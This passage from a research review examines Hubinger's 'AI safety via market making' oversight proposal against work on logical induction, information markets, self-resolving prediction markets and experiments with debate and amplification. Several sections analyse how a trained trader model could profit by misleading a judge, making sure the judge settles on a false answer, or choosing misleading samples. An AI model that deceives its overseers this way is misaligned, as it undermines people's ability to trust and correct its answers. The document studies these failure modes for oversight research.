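The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploit the market. A trader is efficiently computable if it can choose its trades for day n in time at most some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues call a market that meets this criterion a logical inductor and give an algorithm that always produces one. The algorithm goes through the efficient traders one after another, gives each a limited budget and merges them into one large trader. It then sets each day's prices so that this large trader gains almost nothing.

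Several properties follow from the criterion alone. Every price converges, because if one kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could keep buying one share low and selling it high forever, while never risking more than 40 cents. In the limit, every provable statement has a price of $1 and every refutable one has a price of $0. If two statements cannot both be true, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices.

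A logical inductor also learns from track records. Suppose a fast program generates an endless series of true statements, each much harder to prove than the last. The price of the nth statement on day n approaches $1, even if its proof arrives far later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the rest. The high prices are well founded because the proofs eventually arrive, and the traders who bet on the statements are then paid.

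### No date for any one sum

None of this guarantees that the market will have the right answer to a particular sum by a given day. Suppose a logical inductor prices "these eight numbers add up to 33" at 99 cents. A trader who sells one share gains 99 cents once a proof shows that the total is 31, but the criterion rules out only unlimited profits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on a finite number of days never stops a market from being a logical inductor, so it could keep the wrong price for a million days.

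The guarantees hold from some day onwards, but the criterion doesn't limit how late that day may be. For mathematical statements in general, nobody can calculate a safe waiting time. To do so, a program would have to name, for every provable statement and every price below $1, a day after which the statement's price stays above that level. We could then use that program to decide whether any given statement has a proof, which no program can do.

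Hubinger's condition is much stricter, because a single argument that moves a single prediction counts as exploitation. But Hubinger has to assume that training meets this condition. Garrabrant and colleagues have an algorithm that provably meets their weaker condition, though they describe the algorithm as impractical.

### Pooling what many traders know

In a logical inductor, prices improve as proofs arrive. Economists have mostly studied a different task for markets, combining facts scattered among the traders.

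*Computation in a Distributed Information Market* (Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues, 2005) models a market in which each of n traders holds one private bit, a 0 or a 1. The traders share a prior, which assigns a starting probability to every combination of bits. They trade a contract that pays $1 if the bits meet some condition and nothing otherwise. In each round, every trader bids what they think the contract is worth, and the market announces the average bid as the price. The traders then use the price to infer what they can about the others' bits, and bid again until nothing changes.

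Suppose there are two traders, and each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One contract pays if the two bits add up to at least 1, and another pays if they add up to exactly 1.

| Bits held | "At least 1": first price | "At least 1": second price | "Exactly 1": every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.50 |

With the "at least 1" contract, a trader who holds a 1 is sure of the payout and bids $1, while a trader who holds a 0 bids 50 cents. The first price shows how many 1s there are, so the second price is correct.

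The "exactly 1" contract pays out if the two traders' bits differ, which means their exclusive-or is 1. Whichever bit a trader holds, the other trader has an even chance of holding the opposite one. Both therefore always bid 50 cents, the price stays there, and neither learns anything about the other's bit from the price. The traders could settle the question at once by showing each other their bits.

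Feigenbaum and colleagues prove that a market of this kind reaches the right answer under every prior if and only if the contract is a weighted threshold function. In such a contract, each bit can be given a weight so that the contract pays exactly when the weights of the 1s add up to at least 1. For "at least 1", a weight of 1 for each bit works. No weights work for "exactly 1", because each bit would need a weight of at least 1, but the two weights would have to add up to less than 1.

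A threshold contract reaches its correct price in at most n rounds. Some contracts, including one on whether adding two binary numbers produces a final carry, can need n/2 rounds.

The failure on exclusive-or depends on the prior. If each bit had a 60% chance of being 1, a trader with a 1 would bid 40 cents and a trader with a 0 would bid 60. The first price would be 40 cents for two 1s, 50 for one and 60 for none, and the second price would be right. If the chance were 50.1%, the three prices would be 49.9, 50 and 50.1 cents, and traders who saw prices rounded to the nearest cent would learn nothing. Feigenbaum and colleagues assume that traders see the exact price.

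### Traders who may mislead

Feigenbaum and colleagues also assume that everyone bids honestly. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) drops this assumption, so a trader may, for instance, mislead the others early to profit later.

Ostrovsky's result depends on whether traders can all agree on a wrong price. A contract is non-separable if, under some prior, every trader expects the same payout v whatever they have observed, although the true payout may not be v. The exclusive-or contract is an example, since both traders expect 50 cents and the contract never pays that amount. If no such prior exists, the contract is separable.

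As trading nears its end, the price of a separable contract approaches the correct value, meaning the value that someone with all the traders' information would calculate. This holds in every equilibrium. For a non-separable contract, there is some prior and some equilibrium in which the price does not approach that value.

The proof tracks the beliefs of an outsider who watches the trading, which must eventually stabilise. If those beliefs still allow two different payouts, at least one trader can expect a worthwhile profit from correcting the price, however late in the trading, because the contract is separable. A trader who doesn't take that profit isn't playing an equilibrium strategy.

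The form of the contract can determine whether the market reaches the right price. If each trader holds one entry of a list, a contract that pays $1 for every unit of the total is separable, so the market would reach the right price under any prior. If the contract paid only when the total was exactly some number, the price could get stuck, as in the case of two bits.

Later work found limits to this result. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, point out that a small change in what traders know can make a separable contract non-separable, but they also show that nearly every contract works if traders can buy more information cheaply enough. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) studied traders who are unsure of the probabilities and averse to that uncertainty. They showed in theory, and confirmed in an experiment, that separable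 contracts can then fail and that the opening price can influence the outcome.

### Facts, opinions and the judge's trust

All these markets pay out on facts. Proofs settle the shares in logical induction, and in the other two models the traders' information fixes the payout before trading starts. In *AI safety via market making*, the payout is the judge's final answer. Ostrovsky's theorem could then at most imply that the price approaches the judge's answer, whether or not that answer is true. Even this doesn't follow directly, because the theorem assumes that trading can't change the payout, while the trader's arguments are supposed to change the judge's mind.

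Garrabrant and colleagues consider a payout that depends on the market, such as that of a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders want to buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other price, so if they switch abruptly, no price is stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change gradually with the price, which guarantees a price in between at which the trader neither buys nor sells.

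In Ofer's example, one message would persuade the judge to answer yes and another to answer no, which creates the same conflict. Hubinger's trader may switch abruptly between the two messages. If it had to switch gradually, the prediction might settle near 0.5, but that number would depend on how the trader mixed its messages, not on the truth.

The sum also doesn't require pooling information, the problem information markets exist to solve, because both models can read the whole list. Ostrovsky notes that every contract, including exclusive-or, is separable if a single trader knows everything. If the contract paid out on the true total, a trader who could add would push the price to 31. The judge could then read the answer from the price without following any argument.

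A market that pays out on the judge's opinion offers no such shortcut. The trader profits only if the judge comes to believe something, so the judge needs a reason to trust each half-sum. The induction on sums provides that reason by starting from single entries, where the judge's opinion and the truth are the same and the market therefore pays out on facts.

Without that starting point, stability is not evidence of truth, as the cases of circular support showed. When the market gets stuck on exclusive-or, the failure is at least visible, because everyone knows the contract is worth either $1 or nothing, so a price of 50 cents must be wrong. But a predictor with circular support can be completely confident in a false total.

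### When nobody will ever check the answer

Many questions that people want AI systems to answer have no proof or lookup that could settle the bets. Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen designed *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* for such questions, for instance what effect a policy had. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier predictions and add their own. After each prediction, the market closes with a small probability α. The last k participants receive a flat fee, and everyone else receives a payment for moving the prediction closer to the final one. If the final probability of yes is r, a participant who changed the prediction from p to q receives

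r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

The final participant's prediction thus replaces the facts. This is reasonable because, if everyone reports honestly, that participant can infer all the earlier evidence from the predictions and add their own. The theory requires participants to share a prior, reason perfectly and hold evidence that is independent given the true answer.

The gap of k participants prevents exaggeration. Someone whose payment depended on the very next prediction could gain by overstating their evidence. This would make the next person more certain, and confident agreement pays more than hesitant agreement. With a large enough gap, the independent evidence from the participants in between outweighs this influence. By the paper's formula, if each participant has a yes-or-no clue that is right 70% of the time, a gap of six is enough to make honesty the best policy when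 the others are honest. To have about 20 participants paid by score, the designer would close the market with probability 1/26 after each prediction.

This payment rule would also change what Hubinger's trader earns. In the earlier example about whether 8,051 is prime, the judge's final answer was 0.02. Using that answer as r gives these payments:

| Argument | Change in prediction | Hubinger's reward | Payment against the final answer |
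|---|---|---|---|
| No small divisors | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.67 |
| The two factors | 0.70 to 0.05 | 0.65 | 1.08 |
| A second check | 0.05 to 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The misleading remark about small divisors now brings a loss. But the guarantee of honesty does not carry over, because the trader wrote the whole transcript that Hubinger's judge reads. A trader rewarded by this rule could still profit by moving the prediction towards a false answer and then making sure the judge settled on that answer.

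Even under ideal conditions, honest reporting is only one of the equilibria. Participants could all repeat the same prediction regardless of their evidence, although they would then earn nothing. They could also all swap the meanings of yes and no, and nobody would gain by being the only one to stop. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen consider these outcomes less plausible than honesty, but the payments alone do not rule them out.

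A review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), calls the name "self-resolving prediction market" a misnomer, because the design is closer to scoring people against their peers. It is more sceptical of an ordinary market that pays out on its own final price, and compares such a market to a bubble with no underlying value.

One set of real markets did pay out on final prices. Researchers had opened them on whether scientific findings would replicate, but the replications took so long that the researchers settled the markets without them. The markets predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. According to the review, this doesn't support markets that pay out without the facts, because the participants expected the facts to decide their payments when they traded. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen left tests of their own design to future work.

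## What has been tried with actual models

In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger hoped that the training loop would make a language model better at predicting what people think after hearing the relevant arguments, and called for experiments to test this. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a predictor and a trader against each other. The closest work either runs the loop without training or trains a predictor without a trader.

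### One model in both roles

Gho and colleagues ran the largest test of the loop. They had the same language model play both roles, without training it for either. The predictor received a yes-or-no question and wrote a claim, a short justification and a number between 0 and 1. The trader read all three and wrote one sentence, without making anything up, to try to raise or lower the number as far as it could. The predictor then answered again after seeing the trader's arguments. There was no separate judge. The experimenters took the predictor's last number as the final answer and compared it with an answer key.

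One sample question asks whether it was wrong of someone to clean the dishes with dishwashing liquid. The predictor gives 0, meaning certainly not. That number can only go up, so a trader that follows its instructions has to argue that there was something wrong with washing the dishes. A good predictor should ignore that argument.

The questions came from four public collections: TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions; CommonsenseQA 2.0, on everyday knowledge; Scruples, with dilemmas from online advice forums; and ETHICS, which supplied one set on justice and one on commonsense morality. The baseline was the same model's first answer, before any argument. Averaging the reported gains over the five sets gives these figures for each model, in percentage points (B stands for billions of parameters, a measure of a model's size):

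| Family | Average gain over the first answer |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 0.0; 1.7B: 5.6; 4B: 10.5; 8B: 14.0; 14B: 8.3; 32B: 4.0; 235B: 6.5 |
| Llama 3 | 1B: −0.2; 3B: 2.1; 8B: −0.4; 70B: 3.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | nano: 5.9; mini: 1.7; full size: 0.8 |
| gpt-oss | 20B: −1.2; 120B: −0.8 |

Gho and colleagues conclude that medium-sized models gain most, because they can follow an argument but are still uncertain enough to change their answers, while larger models have less room to improve. The Qwen models roughly fit this pattern, although the largest gained more than the second largest. The Llama models don't fit, since the 8B model lost accuracy and the 70B model gained the most. In 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, the final answers were less accurate than the first ones.

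It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the trader. The final answer comes after several rounds of reconsidering that the baseline doesn't get. Simply asking the model to think again the same number of times might improve its answer as much, and the experiment has no control for this.

The stopping rule is also loose, because it lets the last three predictions differ by up to 0.2. A predictor that gave 0.42, 0.50 and 0.58 would stop there, even though its answer had just changed from no to yes and was still rising, so the prediction would not be settled in Hubinger's sense.

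Gho and colleagues also report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but that debate sometimes improved more over its own baseline. They give no table for the accuracy comparison, and too little detail overall to show which method is better.

Without quoted predictions, the experiment can't test the induction proof, but it gives some evidence on a more basic hope, that a trader who only wants to move the prediction will usually move it towards the truth. This held for most of the Qwen models, but Gho and colleagues told the trader not to invent anything and assumed that both sides acted in good faith. Training a trader to maximise movement would make the assumption of good faith much less safe.

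The earlier *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) describes a notebook in which open-weight models (models that anyone can download) play the roles. Holmes built it for a course run by BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, and it won the course's prize for scalable oversight. The project showed that such models can take part in the loop, but Holmes had not yet implemented the steps that would train them, and neither tried to measure accuracy nor claimed to have evaluated the proposal.

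### Learning to add from one's own half-sums

The closest test of the induction proof predates market making. Christiano and colleagues introduced iterated amplification in 2018 and tested it on five tasks, one of which was a sum. The model receives a table that assigns −1, 0 or 1 to each of the 64 strings of six bits. In a question such as 0\*\*1\*\*, a star can be either bit, and the answer is the total over all matching strings, in this case 16 entries. A short program, standing in for the human, replaces the first star with 0 and then with 1, queries the model for the two eight-entry totals, and adds them. If no stars are left, the program looks up the entry. The question with six stars covers the whole table, and its full breakdown contains 127 questions, including itself.

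The model then trains to give the combined answer directly, without splitting the question. The training uses no answer key. At first the model answers at random, so only the smallest questions have reliable targets, and correct answers spread from those to larger questions.

Models trained by amplification learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. The experimenters tested on held-out examples. With every entry non-zero there are 2⁶⁴ possible tables, so the model can't have memorised them and must have learned something like addition. The induction proof does not guarantee this kind of generalisation.

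The experiment also suggests that a judge might not have to check every question in a market-making run. Direct training used tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification used the splitting program only about 10,000 times for the sums, and between 6,000 and 24,000 times across the five tasks, because a second model learned to imitate the program and took its place. However, Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more examples.

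Errors built up from level to level, but they did not stop the model from learning. Christiano and colleagues measured this on another task, in which the model had to predict where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is applied up to 63 times. The program splits a long run of shuffles into two shorter ones. At each level, the combined answers were slightly less accurate than the model's own answers one level down, because each combined answer depended on several of the model's. The model was, in turn, slightly less accurate than the combined answers it was imitating.

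During training, the experimenters made the problems harder whenever the model reproduced at least 85% of its current targets, and they kept including smaller problems afterwards. They also took the sub-answers from an average of the model's recent versions, because early trials suggested that this made training more stable. Both measures would be easy to copy in market making. But the sums were only six splits deep, and a list of a million numbers needs about twenty.

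If market making used the strict judge from the induction proof and discarded any run without an accepted argument, the predictor's task would be almost the same as in the 2018 amplification experiment. The judge's final answer would be the sum of the predictor's own two half-sums, which is also the target in amplification. The 2018 result is therefore good evidence that training can get close to the right endpoint for sums of this size. It is not evidence about the trader, because the experiment did not include one. Nothing in the experiment could earn a reward by staying silent or misleading the judge, and a program that follows fixed rules cannot be persuaded.

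### A question that quotes itself

One of the five tasks breaks the rule that every sub-question must be smaller, although Shah thought simple algorithmic tasks like these would follow it. To find the first step on the shortest path from x to y in a network, the program gives the model that same question. It then gets a second suggestion, either by querying the model again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever is nearer to y. The model also learned this task.

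The circle is harmless here because the wrong answers contradict each other. Suppose the model wrongly sends a traveller from x to z and from z back to x. Each point's distance to the destination would then have to be one more than the other's, which is impossible. The error therefore can't persist, and a random neighbour that does lead to the destination will eventually look better. In Shah's example, the false answers 8 − 5 = 2 and 2 + 5 = 8 are consistent with each other, so they can persist. Whether circular quotations are dangerous depends on whether the judge's checks allow a consistent set of wrong answers.

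### Training a prover and an estimator

Researchers have tried at least once to train models with prover-estimator debate. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover defends one of the answers. In place of a human judge, larger commercial models check the last claim of each debate several times and take a majority vote.

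The estimator and the prover both started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In each of up to 100 rounds, the estimator trained to bring its probabilities closer to the checkers' verdicts. The prover trained by reinforcement learning only every fifth round, which fits the theory that the estimator should be updated more often.

Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's outputs barely differed from those of its starting model. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days for 120 rounds. In a sample transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator assigned nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

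Guan and Hou conclude that this kind of training does not turn the protocol's incentives into learned behaviour, and they call the problem structural rather than a matter of scale. Their evidence that it is structural is weak. The prover got at most 20 updates and hardly changed, which is too little training to show where the incentives lead. The debates were shallow, the models were small even by the standards of 2024, and the checkers' verdicts were noisy. The reward also differed from the one in the theory, where the estimator loses whatever the prover earns. Guan and Hou acknowledge many of these limits and do not regard the result as refuting the protocol. They did not test obfuscated arguments, and they report no accuracy for the final answers.

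The experiment shows that a guarantee about the equilibrium is of little use if training never gets near that equilibrium. Their suggested next step is to start with claims that a program can check exactly, and to train the estimator on its own before letting the prover adapt to it. Questions about sums with a wide margin, such as whether 1,024 digits add up to more than 4,000, would suit this well.

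### Models that call themselves

Researchers have studied models that rely on their own answers to sub-questions, though not in a market. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that can hand a subtask to a fresh copy of itself. The copy starts with an empty context and returns only its final answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) treats these contexts as a stack, where the model reads only the top one and adds each returned answer to the one below. The calling copy sees a sub-answer without the reasoning behind it, much as Hubinger's judge sees a quoted half-sum.

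The theory is also similar. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* proves that a model whose pages hold S symbols can carry out computations exponentially long in S, while an ordinary model would need a single exponentially long page. Hubinger's proof for EXP also replaces one very long text with many short ones.

A recursive model differs from Hubinger's predictor mainly in when it does the work. It computes each sub-answer when it needs it, so adding a million numbers by halving down to single entries would take about two million calls every time. Hubinger's predictor would do that work in training and then answer at once, but its quoted half-sum may come from an earlier, worse stage of training. A recursive model also has no trader choosing what to quote and no judge to persuade.

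Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh built a working server that is closer to a market. A language model uses it to buy information for a user and can consult the same market about what to buy. They suggest using it for question-and-answer sites and fact-checking. Their paper presents the software but does not measure whether it improves decisions.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) bears on whether a predictor could handle lists longer than those in its training. It notes that models trained on problems of one length often fail on longer ones. It addresses this by training the model repeatedly on its own answers to slightly harder problems, and cites earlier work in which this method took a model from adding 6-digit numbers to adding 24-digit ones. These answers do not come with smaller answers that a judge could look up, as a sum of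 two quoted halves does.

### The missing experiments

Nobody appears to have trained market making with quoted predictions, even on sums. The 2018 task would need only a trader that can present the accepted argument, write something else or stay silent, and a judge whose strictness the experimenter can adjust. Because the judge would be a program, the experimenter could list every argument it accepts and count the questions on which one of them would still move the prediction. This count would measure how far the predictions are from unexploitable, and the experimenter could track its fall during training.

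The experimenter could also measure the share of totals that are correct, and the share that equal the sum of the predictor's own two half-sums, whether or not they are correct. A gap between these two shares would reveal errors that the judge's checks miss. Running amplification on the same tables would show whether the trader improves or worsens the results. The experimenter could then let the judge give a little weight to estimates from a sample, and see whether a trained trader learns to pick misleading samples, as Shah predicted.

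There also seems to be no published experiment based on Shah's coin example. With 100 coins and ten arguments, the most useful measurement would be how much the predictor's opening estimate rises for each additional head. It should rise by 1 if the predictor reports the truth, by 0.1 if the trader reveals coins at random, and not at all if the trader reveals heads and tails equally often. If the test is repeated with a judge who accepts only quoted half-counts, the estimate should rise by 1 per head. A smaller rise would mean that training was not reaching the endpoint of the induction proof, even with the judge that the proof requires.
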